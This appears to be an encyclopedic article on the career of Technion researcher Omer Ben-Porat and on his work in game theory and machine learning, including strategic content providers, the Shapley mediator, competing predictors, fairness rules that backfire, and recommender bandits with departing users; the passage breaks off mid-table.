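# Omer Ben-Porat: career and research, from doctoral work on strategic behaviour to the Technion faculty

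## Education, appointments and field of research

Omer Ben-Porat researches machine learning and game theory at the Technion–Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa. Machine learning software improves its predictions or decisions using data, and game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices. Ben-Porat's personal page at the Technion lists two current subjects: recommender systems that account for the incentives they create, and strategic behaviour in the presence of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

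Ben-Porat is an assistant professor, a rank also given on his page as senior lecturer. His faculty's staff page, Technion's *Ben-Porat, Omer*, still listed him at that rank in August 2026. Apart from two years at Tel Aviv University, he has spent his academic career from his doctorate onwards in the same Technion faculty, which changed its name during that time.

### The Technion, industry and the doctorate

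The earliest dates come from the *Honors & Awards* page of Ben-Porat's website. Between 2012 and 2015 he made the Technion President's Honor Roll, for the top 3%, six times. In 2014 the Faculty of Industrial Engineering and Management gave him its Na'or award for operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. The dates and the faculty that gave the prize suggest that he was an undergraduate there, but his published biographies do not name a first degree or the year he completed it.

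He worked in industry before receiving the last of his student honours. According to the *Experience* page of the same website, he was a machine learning developer on Intel's Advanced Analytics Team in Haifa in 2014–2015.

The biographies give no starting date for the doctorate either, but Ben-Porat was a doctoral student by 2017 at the latest, when he won his faculty's Outstanding PhD Student Award. He may have started a year or two earlier. In 2015–2016 he was a teaching assistant at the Technion for a course in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and in 2016–2017 he coordinated academic affairs for graduate students in the Technion Student Association. He then received two Technion scholarships for doctoral students, the Daniel in 2017–2018 and the Jacobs in 2018–2019.

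Ben-Porat spent two summers of his doctorate as a research intern, at Yahoo in Haifa in 2017 and at Google in Mountain View, California, in 2019. He spent much of the rest of it teaching. He assisted in courses on probability, statistical learning and electronic commerce, and the Technion gave him its award for excellent teaching assistants four times between 2016 and 2019. From 2018 he also lectured to MBA students on machine learning in Python, in a course he designed. His last post as a teaching assistant, in 2020, was in mechanism design for data science. Mechanism design is a branch of game theory in which the designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about.

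Ben-Porat completed a doctorate at the Technion in 2020 with a thesis titled *Strategic Behavior in Prediction and Recommendation*. In 2021 the thesis won the doctoral dissertation award of the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence (IAAI). The association set up the award in 2018 for doctoral candidates in Israel who study artificial intelligence. The runner-up was Roee Aharoni of Bar-Ilan University, with a thesis on language processing. The IAAI's list of winners has nine names up to 2026, and Ben-Porat's is the only one from the Technion.

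Moshe Tennenholtz supervised the thesis. He joined the Technion in 1993 and works on the interplay between computer science and game theory. He also founded the basic research activity at Microsoft's development centre in Israel, according to Technion's *Tennenholtz Moshe*. He won two major awards for 2012, the Allen Newell Award (Microsoft Research, *Tennenholtz Receives Allen Newell Award*) and the Autonomous Agents Research Award. The second honoured his contributions to the foundations of multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs or people act at once, according to ACM SIGAI's *Moshe Tennenholtz (2012 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2024).

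Ben-Porat took his doctorate, in machine learning and game theory, at Technion's Faculty of Industrial Engineering and Management, and returned there as a member of staff in 2022. The faculty had opened as a separate unit in 1958 with economics, statistics, psychology and sociology alongside engineering, and later recruits brought in game theory, databases and AI. On 1 January 2023 it was renamed the Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences. In Technion's *The Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences* (2023), the dean, Rann Smorodinsky, explains that research and teaching had shifted over two decades and that the old name no longer reflected most of the staff, students and alumni. The titles and contents of the study programmes did not change.

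The faculty's staff page credits Ben-Porat with a JP Morgan fellowship for doctoral students, but this award is less well documented than his others from those years. His own honours page omits it, despite including one-year scholarships. A biography on the website of the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also mentions the fellowship and describes him as a postdoctoral fellow in Tel Aviv. The Technion MBA programme's page, Technion's *Dr. Omer Ben-Porat*, repeats the faculty's text. None of these sources gives a year. The bank made its first AI research fellowships for doctoral students in 2019, as Columbia University's *11 Graduate Students Selected for Prestigious Fellowships* reports, so if Ben-Porat's award belongs to that scheme, it came late in his doctorate. The award is probably genuine, but academic biographies usually originate with their subjects, so these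 may amount to a single source. An announcement by the bank would be better evidence.

### Tel Aviv and the return to Haifa

From 2020 to 2022, Ben-Porat was a postdoctoral researcher at Tel Aviv University's School of Computer Science, hosted by Yishay Mansour. Mansour studies the theory of machine learning, especially how a program should act while it is still learning, and the connections between machine learning and game theory. He has been a full professor at Tel Aviv since 1998, became a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery in 2014, and also holds a post at Google Research. Mansour lists Ben-Porat as one of eight postdoctoral fellows in his curriculum vitae.

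Ben-Porat held a Rothschild fellowship for the first of these years, 2020–2021, and declined a Fulbright fellowship for the same period. Yad Hanadiv, the Rothschild family's foundation in Israel, awards the Rothschild fellowship to let young scholars spend time at leading institutions abroad. Yad Hanadiv's *2021 Rothschild Fellows* (2021) lists 28 names for 2020, including Ben-Porat's under data science, and he is not among the five marked as withdrawn.

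Tel Aviv is a slightly surprising place for the holder of such an award, but the pandemic probably explains it. In the same booklet, the foundation's directors write that some 2020 fellows could not reach their destinations and remained in Israel. They do not name those fellows, so it is a guess that Ben-Porat was one of them, though the dates fit.

Ben-Porat joined the Technion faculty in 2022. That year he taught electronic commerce models to undergraduate and graduate students, and machine learning for business on a master's programme that the Technion ran jointly with Mannheim Business School in Germany. He has also worked as a machine learning consultant since 2020, and names Matrix, AppsFlyer and Lightblocks among his clients in *Omer Ben-Porat (עומר בן-פורת)*.

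### How a recommendation rule shapes what it ranks

Ben-Porat's descriptions of his field have changed in emphasis. His postdoctoral biography placed his interests between machine learning and economics. A later biography, on the conference-video site Underline, lists "strategic, societal, and economic aspects of ML", and his current page adds language models. All three concern settings in which people learn how an algorithm treats them and adjust their behaviour.

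A *recommender system* is software that chooses which items, such as videos, news or advertisements, to show each user. A *content provider* is a person or firm that supplies those items. An engineer can treat the stock of items as fixed and predict only which of them each user will like best. This is reasonable for a library of old films, but less so for an online video platform whose providers watch their audience figures and decide every week what to make next. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (2018), a paper from Ben-Porat's doctoral years, focuses on such providers.

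Suppose a platform has 100 viewers, of whom 70 want cookery and 30 want chess. Its two video makers, Ana and Leo, each cover one topic at a time and care only about views. The platform shows each viewer a video on the topic they want, splits those viewers equally between the makers if both cover it, and shows nothing if neither does.

At first Ana makes cookery videos and gets 70 views, while Leo makes chess videos and gets 30. Leo works out that half of the cookery audience is 35 viewers, so he switches to cookery. Neither his tastes nor the viewers' have changed. He switches because cookery gets him five more views under this rule. This is an example of *strategic behaviour*, which means choosing actions to gain the most from a system, given how it works and what others do.

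The four possible combinations give these views:

| | Leo makes cookery | Leo makes chess |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana makes cookery** | Ana 35, Leo 35 | Ana 70, Leo 30 |
| **Ana makes chess** | Ana 30, Leo 70 | Ana 15, Leo 15 |

Once both are making cookery videos, neither has a reason to switch, because whoever went back to chess alone would drop from 35 views to 30. Game theorists call a set of choices like this, in which no player can gain by changing alone, a *pure Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash. "Pure" means that each player chooses one action instead of picking at random among several. This example has only one such equilibrium, because in each of the other three cells of the table at least one maker would gain by switching.

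Leo's switch leaves the audience worse off. *Welfare* is the sum of the benefits a group receives, counted here as one for every viewer who gets a video on the topic they want. Viewers' welfare fell from 100 to 70 after the switch because the chess enthusiasts now have nothing to watch. The makers are also worse off as a pair, since Leo gained five views and Ana lost 35. The platform always gave each viewer the best match available, but its rule rewarded one topic over the other, and the losses came from the resulting change in the catalogue.

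A different rule can fix this. The platform could show videos to only 80% of a topic's audience whenever both makers cover that topic, and leave the remaining slots empty. Two cookery makers would then share 56 views, or 28 each, so Leo would do better with the 30 views from chess. In equilibrium, the makers cover different topics (either can take chess), and viewers' welfare is back at 100. The platform then leaves no slots empty, because the makers no longer choose the same topic. With a fixed catalogue, the second rule could only hurt viewers, so an engineer who tested both rules on last month's videos would reject it.

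The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If changing topic were as bad for Leo as losing six views, he would stay with chess under the original rule and the problem would not arise. In the example, both makers also know the size of each audience, whereas real providers have to estimate it from experience.

Some systems have no pure Nash equilibrium. For example, a newcomer may gain by copying an established maker's topic, while the established maker gains by moving away from the copy. Each move gives the other a reason to move again, so they never settle. The designer of such a platform cannot forecast what its catalogue will contain, and a welfare figure calculated today may be wrong after the next change of topic.

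## Doctoral research with Moshe Tennenholtz

In 2016, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz presented a paper on facility location games, in which competing firms choose where to locate. Much of the doctoral work that followed treats recommendation and prediction as similar contests for an audience. The pair wrote most of the papers described below without other co-authors. Itay Rosenberg joined them for three papers on content providers and publishers, one of which Gregory Goren also co-wrote. Gal Bahar and Kevin Leyton-Brown co-wrote a paper with them that was presented in 2020. Other co-authors from these years include Roi Reichart, Elad Yom-Tov, Reshef Meir and Ofra Amir.

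The work belongs to a wider programme, which Tennenholtz and a Technion colleague, Oren Kurland, surveyed in *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems*. They criticise the standard practice of ranking items by how likely each one is to be relevant, because it ignores how publishers respond. For example, a publisher whose page mixes common and unique information may delete the unique part to rank higher in common searches, and users then lose it. Some evidence suggests that people respond to rankings strategically. In one class, students competed for bonus marks by writing documents that a search engine would rank highly, and they tended to imitate earlier winners. The contest was small and tested only changes to the text, but most of the theory below has no behavioural evidence of its own.

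### A fair and stable recommender system

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz looked for a display rule under which content providers can always reach a stable set of choices. Each provider picks one item from a finite list, and each user has a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 for every item. The recommender system, or "mediator", may choose randomly among the providers' items or show a user nothing, as when an app shows no advertisement. A provider earns one unit each time a user sees its item.

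Their first example has three users and two providers. Provider 1 can offer item l1 or item l2, while provider 2 has only l3.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **l1 (provider 1)** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **l2 (provider 1)** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **l3 (provider 2)** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose the system always shows each user the item they like best. Provider 1 then offers l1, which wins users 2 and 3 and earns it 2, rather than l2, which would win only user 3 and earn it 1. The users would be better off with l2, because their total satisfaction with the best available item would be 2.6 instead of 2.0. But provider 1 gains nothing by raising user 3's satisfaction from 0.2 to 0.9, since 0.2 is already enough to beat l3.

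Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz wanted a rule that treats providers fairly, which they defined by four properties:

- Null player: the system never shows a user an item that the user values at zero.
- Symmetry: two items that a user likes equally have the same chance of display to that user.
- User independence: adding or removing other users does not change what a given user is likely to see.
- Leader monotonicity: a user's favourite item has a strictly higher chance of display than any item the user likes less.

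They also required stability, meaning that a pure Nash equilibrium exists for any set of providers, items, users and tastes. Showing all users their favourite item is fair but not stable. Showing items with probabilities proportional to satisfaction is not stable either. Picking at random among all the items a user likes to any degree is stable, but it gives the favourite no advantage.

Their first theorem is that no rule can be fair, stable and "complete", where a complete rule always shows an item. The proof uses a game that works like rock, paper, scissors. Two providers choose from the same three items, and the three users' satisfaction levels are 0, 1 and 0.5 for the first item, 0.5, 0 and 1 for the second, and 1, 0.5 and 0 for the third. The proof also covers any other positive values in place of 1 and 0.5. If everyone sees their favourite, the second item beats the first by two users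 to one, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. A provider that is losing can always switch to an item that wins. So can a provider that has matched its rival's item, which gets it at most half of the three users. A complete rule that meets the first three fairness properties can stop this cycle only by tossing a fair coin between any two items that a user likes at all, and that breaks leader monotonicity.

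The solution is to show nothing some of the time. The chance of an empty slot has to depend on how much the user would like the items on offer, because a similar proof rules out leaving a fixed share of slots empty. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz set that chance with the *Shapley value*, a rule that assigns each player the average value it adds over all orders in which the players could join. They apply it to each user separately. The value of a group of providers is the user's satisfaction with the best item in the group, and each provider's Shapley value is the probability that its item is shown.

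Take user 3 when provider 1 offers l2. If provider 1 joins first, it adds 0.9. If it joins second, it improves on l3 by 0.8. The average is 0.85, so the *Shapley mediator* shows l2 to this user 85% of the time. It shows l3 5% of the time and nothing in the remaining 10%. The same calculation for all three users gives the payoffs printed in the paper, 0.70 for l1 and 1.60 for l2:

| Provider 1 offers | Its payoff if users see their favourite | Its payoff under the Shapley mediator | Users' total satisfaction with the best available item |
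|---|---|---|---|
| **l1** | 2 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| **l2** | 1 | 1.60 | 2.6 |

Provider 1 now prefers l2, because its payoff depends on how much it adds for each user as well as on whether it wins.

Calculating a Shapley value from its definition can be slow, since ten providers can join in more than 3.6 million orders. The mediator avoids this by using a lottery. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, discards every item whose satisfaction level is below that number, and picks at random from the rest, or shows nothing if no items remain. This gives exactly the Shapley probabilities, and the running time grows only in proportion to the number of providers.

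The mediator always produces an equilibrium because the game has a potential function, a number calculated from all the providers' choices. When one provider alone changes item, this number changes by exactly as much as that provider's payoff, so every profitable switch raises it. There are only finitely many combinations of items, so providers who keep making profitable switches one at a time must eventually reach a combination where no provider can gain by switching alone, which is a pure Nash equilibrium.

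The Shapley mediator is also the only fair and stable rule that satisfies a further condition, "efficiency", which requires the total chance of showing a user something to equal that user's highest satisfaction level. The uniqueness result depends on this condition, so it is weaker than it first sounds. Running the same lottery on the square roots of the satisfaction levels would also be fair and stable, since square roots preserve each user's order of preference, and it would leave fewer slots empty.

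### What the users get

In the example, the three users see nothing 10%, 20% and 10% of the time, and they sometimes see the item they like less. Their expected satisfaction still adds up to 2.145, compared with 2 when everyone sees their favourite and provider 1 responds with l1. The whole gain comes from provider 1 offering l2 instead of l1. If it offered l2 regardless, showing everyone their favourite would bring the total to 2.6.

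This advantage is not general. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz compared the best total that users could get under any rule and any choice of items with the total they get in the worst equilibrium. The ratio of the first total to the second has no upper limit under the Shapley mediator when an empty slot is worth nothing to users. For example, if there is one user and one item with a satisfaction level of 0.01, the mediator shows the item 1% of the time, so the user gets a hundredth of what they would get by always seeing it. The ratio also has no upper limit under a rule that always shows users their favourite item, because a provider may earn more by barely satisfying two users than by delighting one.

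The mediator does much better when users would rather see no item, as with advertisements that interrupt an app. Its ratio is then at most 4, and numerical calculations lower that bound to 1.76, while the ratio for showing favourites still has no limit. The case for the mediator is therefore stronger for advertising than for a news feed, where an empty slot has little value.

Providers have a firmer guarantee. With N providers, the best possible number of displays is at most (2N − 1)/N times the number in the worst equilibrium, so they never lose more than half of the possible displays. Stability guarantees that providers settle, but they can still lose many displays and settle on a poor catalogue. In the earlier example of cookery and chess videos, if any video on the right topic fully satisfies a viewer, the Shapley mediator gives the same payoffs as the original rule whether the two makers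 cover the same popular topic or different ones. Leo therefore still abandons chess.

The American Technion Society's *Don't Let Them Pull Your Leg* (2019), a news item for the university's supporters, describes the algorithm as "providing the user with the best recommendation". This overstates what it does, because the mediator works by sometimes withholding the best recommendation.

### Predictors that compete

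Accuracy can be a poor goal for a company whose customers compare it with a rival. Tennenholtz and Kurland give the example of two search engines, where each user prefers the engine that gives a higher rank to the page they want. If one engine ranks pages by popularity, the other can move the most popular page to the bottom and every other page up one place. It then wins all the users except those who wanted the most popular page.

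Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's *Best Response Regression* (2017) applied this idea to regression, the prediction of a numerical value such as the price of a flat. A newcomer competes with an established expert and wins on each flat whose price it estimates more accurately. It can learn from past sales, where it knows the flat's characteristics, the price and the size of the expert's error.

Suppose three flats sell for $100,000, $100,000 and $160,000, and each competitor must give one estimate for all three. An expert who minimises the sum of squared errors, the usual method, will choose the average, $120,000. A newcomer who says $100,000 wins two of the three flats but is off by $60,000 on the last. By saying $119,000 instead, the newcomer would win the same two flats with a total squared error only about 0.1% higher than the expert's.

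The second tactic works more widely. If the expert uses a linear formula, the newcomer can blend its own formula with the expert's, keeping all its wins on the known sales while bringing its total error as close to the expert's as it likes. To find the formula with the most wins, the algorithm groups possible formulas by whether they win, overshoot or undershoot on each known sale. For a fixed number of characteristics, linear formulas produce few enough patterns to search. The problem becomes NP-hard if the number of characteristics can grow, so there is probably no fast exact method.

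For their experiments they therefore gave a standard optimisation program one minute to find a good answer. They used 506 records of house values in Boston and randomly split them into training and test data 1,000 times. The newcomer was closer on 64.1% of the test records against an expert who minimised squared errors, and on 57.0% against one who minimised absolute errors. It was still closer on more than half when the expert had already seen the test records. By each expert's own measure, the newcomer's error on the test records was about 0.1% lower than the squared-error expert's and 0.2% higher than the absolute-error expert's.

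These are clear wins, but the opponent was not trying to win, as one referee objected in the reviews NeurIPS published of *Best Response Regression* (2017). The same referee doubted that being closest most of the time is the right aim in many settings, and gave the example of a self-driving car that badly misjudges the distance to the next car in 1% of situations. Another referee found the blending result reassuring but was concerned that it covers only linear opponents. *Best Response Regression* defends its aim by arguing that a seller of estimates for small flats can tolerate being badly wrong about large ones. That is reasonable for some businesses but does not answer the safety objection.

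In *Regression Equilibrium*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2019) replaced the passive opponent with predictors that all respond to one another. They also changed the rule for winning users, so that each user accepts any estimate within a personal tolerance and picks at random among the predictors who meet it. Suppose three flats sell for $100,000 and two for $160,000, two competitors again give one estimate each, and sellers tolerate an error of $10,000. If both competitors say $100,000, they share three sellers and get 1.5 each on average. Either can do better by saying $160,000 and taking the other two sellers. That competitor is then deliberately wrong about most flats, and neither has a reason to change its estimate.

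For any finite set of past sales, such a game always has a pure Nash equilibrium, again because it has a potential function. Predictors who keep making worthwhile improvements quickly reach an approximate equilibrium. With high probability, this is also an approximate equilibrium for the whole market if the sample is large enough and each predictor's set of possible formulas is not too complex. In simulations with two linear predictors and 12 artificial datasets, the two settled on different lines even when the data followed a single straight line. Together they gave almost every user an accurate enough estimate when tolerances were generous, but about half the users got none when tolerances were strict.

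The equilibrium result depends on the tolerances. If users reward only the most accurate predictor, as in the 2017 paper, there may be no pure equilibrium, even an approximate one. The counterexample, which Yakov Babichenko simplified, spreads the data over three squares that no straight line fits well. Whatever two lines the competitors choose, one competitor can switch lines and win nearly two-thirds of the users. The existence result covers markets in which users accept any prediction that is good enough, and it is an open question how many real markets are like that.

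The acknowledgements in the 2019 paper list a JPMorgan Chase PhD fellowship as support for Ben-Porat's work, so he held the award by May of that year.

### When a fairness rule harms the people it should protect

Banks, employers and courts use algorithms to make decisions about people, and regulators may require those algorithms to treat groups equally by some statistical measure. In *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), Ben-Porat, Fedor Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz examined how a self-interested bank would respond to such a requirement. Sandomirskiy was also at the Technion at the time. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021.

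Their main example has two groups of applicants, scaled up here to 300 each, with three types of applicant in each group. The bank can see an applicant's group and type but not whether they will repay.

| Applicants who would repay | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| **Group B** | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 2 from each default, so it lends only when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. It approves 200 people in group A and 100 in group B. Every applicant values a loan equally, so group B is the disadvantaged group.

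The regulator does not know how much people value loans and chooses equal opportunity, a well-known rule that requires the bank to lend to the same share of reliable borrowers in each group. The bank lends to 150 of the 175 reliable borrowers in group A, or six-sevenths, and to all 100 in group B, so group A is behind by the regulator's measure.

The bank can close the gap by lending more in group A or less in group B. Lending to everyone of type 3 in group A would bring 25 repayments and 75 defaults, a net loss of 125. Refusing a seventh of the reliable borrowers in group B would cost the bank only about 14, so it refuses them. Group B, which was already worse off, loses about 14 loans, and the share of its applicants who are approved falls from a third to two-sevenths. Both groups now score six-sevenths on the regulator's measure.

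Ben-Porat and colleagues call the cause a *mismatch* between the welfare the regulator assumes and the welfare people actually get. They also prove that a rule equalising assumed welfare cannot harm the disadvantaged group if that group is behind in both assumed and actual welfare. The bank's most profitable way of complying always puts the common level between the two groups' original levels, so the group that is behind on the regulator's measure never moves down, and none of its members loses a loan they would otherwise have had. The regulator does not need to measure welfare exactly. For instance, if its estimate of each person's benefit is wrong by a factor of at most 1.5, the rule is safe whenever one group's measured welfare is more than 2.25 times the other's.

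A "safe" rule may not help the disadvantaged group, however. Suppose the regulator in the example had required equal approval rates instead, which correctly identifies group B as disadvantaged. Lending to another 100 people in group B would cost the bank 200, because none of them would repay, while refusing 100 people in group A would cost it only 25. The bank would therefore refuse the people in group A. Group B would still have 100 loans, so the rule would not harm it, but nobody would benefit.

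Ben-Porat retold the argument for general readers during his time in Tel Aviv, in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *How to Avoid Harmful Algorithmic Fairness?* (2021). Drawing on other researchers' work, he adds that a rule that leads a bank to lend to people who cannot repay may lower the whole group's creditworthiness over time. His real-world example is "Ban the Box", a policy in several US states that stops employers from checking criminal records until late in the hiring process. Doleac and Hansen found that employers without this information discriminated against demographic groups that include more ex-offenders.

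He advises regulators to aim to improve welfare, which is hard to measure, and to be wary of whatever seems fair at first glance. He recommends large field experiments, regular checks after a rule takes effect, and cooperation between computer scientists and economists. He does not expect a purely computational solution. This advice fits the theorem, because a regulator needs evidence from outside the algorithm to know which group is really worse off.

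Other work has reached similar conclusions through different arguments. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) examines the moral case for fairness rules and also concludes that enforcing a fairness measure can harm the people it was meant to protect. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green goes further and objects to judging fairness at a single point of decision. He argues that an algorithm can pass such a test and still deepen injustice, because the test leaves out the conditions that produced the applicants' differences. He would first reduce those inequalities, then reduce the harm that an unfavourable decision does.

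This is a fair challenge to the bank model, which takes repayment rates as given and counts only the benefit of the loan. No lending rule in the example can do much for the 200 people in group B who would default. Green would start by asking why they cannot repay and what happens to them when the bank turns them down. Green's approach has no counterpart to the theorem, though, and a regulator who has to approve or reject a lending rule still needs to know whether it will backfire.

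## Research at Google and Tel Aviv on users and creators who leave

The content providers in Ben-Porat's doctoral models change what they offer to win more users, but they never leave. In practice, a video maker may quit if the audience is too small to cover the bills, and a user may close the app after poor recommendations. Ben-Porat has studied these departures in papers with researchers at Google, with Mansour's group in Tel Aviv, and with Rotem Torkan and Gur Keinan at the Technion. In all of them, the recommendation that looks best now can be a mistake because it affects which users and creators stay.

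### Bandit problems and regret

Two of the papers start from a *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options of unknown value, where each choice earns a reward and gives information. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines, so researchers call the options "arms". A news site faces this problem when it picks an article for each visitor. It can exploit what it knows by showing the article with the best record so far, or explore by showing one that few people have seen.

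*Regret* is the reward a learning algorithm loses compared with the best policy it could have followed. Suppose 60% of visitors would click on one article and 50% on another. A site that shows the weaker article to 100 of its first 1,000 visitors has an expected regret of 10 clicks. Theorists call regret linear if it keeps growing in proportion to the number of visitors, and they treat it as a failure to learn because the site keeps losing clicks through poor choices. If regret grows more slowly, for example with the square root of the number of visitors, the average loss per visitor shrinks towards zero.

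In the standard problem, a bad choice loses only one click, because the article is still there and the next visitor arrives as usual. When people can leave, a single choice can do lasting harm.

### Providers who need an audience

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studies providers who leave. According to a footnote, Ben-Porat did part of the work as an intern at Google Research. The footnote gives no year, but the timing is consistent with his internship in the summer of 2019. Martin Mladenov, Kevin Swersky and Craig Boutilier were at Google Research, while Elliot Creager and Richard Zemel were at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

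In their model, each provider needs a minimum amount of attention in every period and quits for good if it gets less. A "myopic" system always gives each user the best match available, regardless of these minimums. The paper's first example has six users and three providers, A, B and C, each of which needs two users per period. In the figures below, the example's one adjustable number is 0.1.

| | Myopic, first period | Myopic, later periods | Planned matching, every period |
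|---|---|---|---|
| **Users 1 and 2** | A, benefit 2 each | A, 2 each | A, 2 each |
| **User 3** | A, 1.1 | A, 1.1 | B, 0.9 |
| **User 4** | B, 2 | B, 2 | B, 2 |
| **User 5** | B, 1.1 | B, 1.1 | C, 0.9 |
| **User 6** | C, 2 | B, 0 | C, 2 |
| **Total** | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

Under myopic matching, C gets only one user and quits, so user 6 must use B, which is worth nothing to them. The planned matching sends user 5 to C so that C stays. That would leave B one user short, so user 3 moves to B. Users 3 and 5 each lose 0.2 per period, and user 6 keeps a benefit of 2. Moving user 3 straight to C would also keep all three providers, but user 3 would get nothing from C and the total would be only 9.1.

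The planning method chooses which providers to keep and matches users to them so that each provider gets enough attention. It counts only the users' benefit, so it supports a provider only when users gain from it overall. The problem is NP-hard, but Mladenov and colleagues proved that adding providers one at a time until no more can be added guarantees a fixed fraction of the best possible welfare. Their experiments used a faster method that solves an easier version of the problem, in which a provider can be partly kept, and then rounds each answer to yes or no.

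They tested it in a simulation with 50 providers and about 900 users, each of whom received four recommendations per period. Some topics were popular, and others had a few loyal followers.

| | Average welfare | Providers remaining | Largest loss to any user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All four recommendations count equally: planned** | 63.6 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| **All four recommendations count equally: myopic** | 48.6 | 11.8 | 36.6 |
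| **Each counts a tenth of the one before: planned** | 18.0 | 47.2 | 7.2 |
| **Each counts a tenth of the one before: myopic** | 13.5 | 11.8 | 10.2 |

The last column compares each user's result with the result under a policy designed for that user alone. Planning raises welfare by 31% when all recommendations count equally, although the largest individual loss is slightly higher. When later recommendations matter little, the system can use them to support niche providers while giving up almost nothing, and the largest individual loss also falls.

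The planned system also kept more providers and served users better on average in simulations that took tastes from film ratings or lists of Twitter followers. On artificial data, a system that spread attention by choosing providers at random, with better odds for better matches, did worse than the myopic one.

The main simplification is that the system knows every user's tastes and every provider's threshold. The providers are also simpler than those in the doctoral papers, because they can only stay or quit. The researchers built the quitting rule into the simulation, so the results measure the harm that myopic matching would do if providers behaved this way, but are not evidence that real providers do.

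### Users who leave after a poor recommendation

During the Tel Aviv fellowship, Ben-Porat turned to studying impatient users. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) examines a site that recommends articles by category to one user after another. Ben-Porat wrote the paper with Lee Cohen of Tel Aviv, Mansour, and Liu Leqi and Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University. Ben-Porat, Cohen and Leqi contributed equally.

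Users who click stay for another recommendation, but those who don't may leave the site for good. The goal is to get as many clicks as possible before each user leaves. Users belong to types with different tastes, but their types are hidden from the site.

If there is only one type of user, the best policy is to show the same category every time. For each category, let P be the chance of a click and Λ the chance that a user who does not click will leave. Each recommendation ends the visit with probability Λ(1 − P), so a visit lasts 1/(Λ(1 − P)) recommendations on average. The expected number of clicks is P/(Λ(1 − P)), and the site should pick the category for which this is highest.

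If half of users click on a sports article and half of those who do not click leave, sports gets 0.5/(0.5 × 0.5) = 2 clicks per user. If 40% click on an economics article and a fifth of the others leave, economics gets 0.4/(0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 3.3 clicks. Economics gets more clicks despite being less popular because fewer users leave.

For two types, the paper makes a much stronger simplification: there are only two categories, and every user leaves after the first article they do not click on. A click now tells the site something about the user's type. The paper gives this example:

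| Chance of a click | Type X (40% of users) | Type Y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| **Category 1** | 50% | 28% |
| **Category 2** | 40% | 39% |

Always showing category 1 earns 0.633 clicks per user, and always showing category 2 earns 0.650. The best policy shows category 2 six times and then switches to category 1 for anyone still there. Type X users are slightly more likely than other users to click on category 2, so six clicks raise the probability that a user is type X from 40% to about 44%. Category 2 is still more likely to get the next click, at 39% against 38%, but category 1 is the better choice because a type X user who is shown it will probably stay longer.

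The gain over always showing category 2 is only about 17 clicks per million users, which a business could safely ignore in this example. Missing it still counts as linear regret, because a site that never switches keeps losing those clicks at the same rate.

With two types of user, the best policy never needs to switch categories more than once. If both types prefer the same category, the site should always show it. If each type clicks more than the other on a different category, showing one fixed category is again best. Switching can help only when one type clicks more on both categories and the two types prefer different categories.

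The site does not know the click rates in advance, so it has to learn which policy is best. The algorithm treats each whole policy, such as "category 2 six times, then category 1", as one arm of a bandit. For each new user it picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, the average result so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. There are infinitely many possible switching points, but very long visits are so rare that the algorithm can ignore late switches, so it needs to compare only about ln T policies, where T is the number of users.

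The algorithm's expected regret is at most of order √T ln T, where T is the number of users, so a hundred times as many users raises the bound somewhat more than tenfold. With one type of user and K categories, the bound is of order √(KT log T) + K log T. The paper leaves open how to learn with two types when there are more categories, or when users sometimes forgive a bad recommendation.

In *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* and *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (both 2025), Keinan and Ben-Porat allow any number of user types and categories but assume that the system already knows each type's tastes. They prove that, under broad conditions, the best policy eventually settles on one category, and they give a search algorithm that beats a leading general-purpose solver when there are many user types.

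Planning matters far more in their example than in the earlier one. Half the users like category 1 with probability 0.95 and category 2 with probability 0.79. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.81. Category 2 is the safer first choice, but always showing it yields only 4.01 likes per user. Always showing category 1 yields 9.55, because the users who enjoy it stay for a long time, even though most of the others leave at once.

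### Learning which providers to keep

Back at the Technion, Ben-Porat returned to providers who quit, this time without assuming that the system knows what users like. In *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023) treat each provider as an arm in a bandit problem. A provider leaves for good if the system shows it too few times in any phase, such as a month. The system can see each user's type but has to learn how common the types are and how much each type likes each provider.

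Sometimes the system should show a user a provider that suits them less, to keep that provider from leaving. Ben-Porat and Torkan call this *arm subsidy*. In their examples, each phase has 100 users, type 1 users like only provider 1, and type 2 users like only provider 2.

| Type 1 and type 2 users per phase, on average | Views needed by providers 1 and 2 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| **50 and 50** | 40 and 40 | Subsidise either provider in the rare phases when it would fall short |
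| **50 and 50** | 10 and 60 | Subsidise provider 2 in almost every phase |
| **90 and 10** | 10 and 60 | Let provider 2 go |

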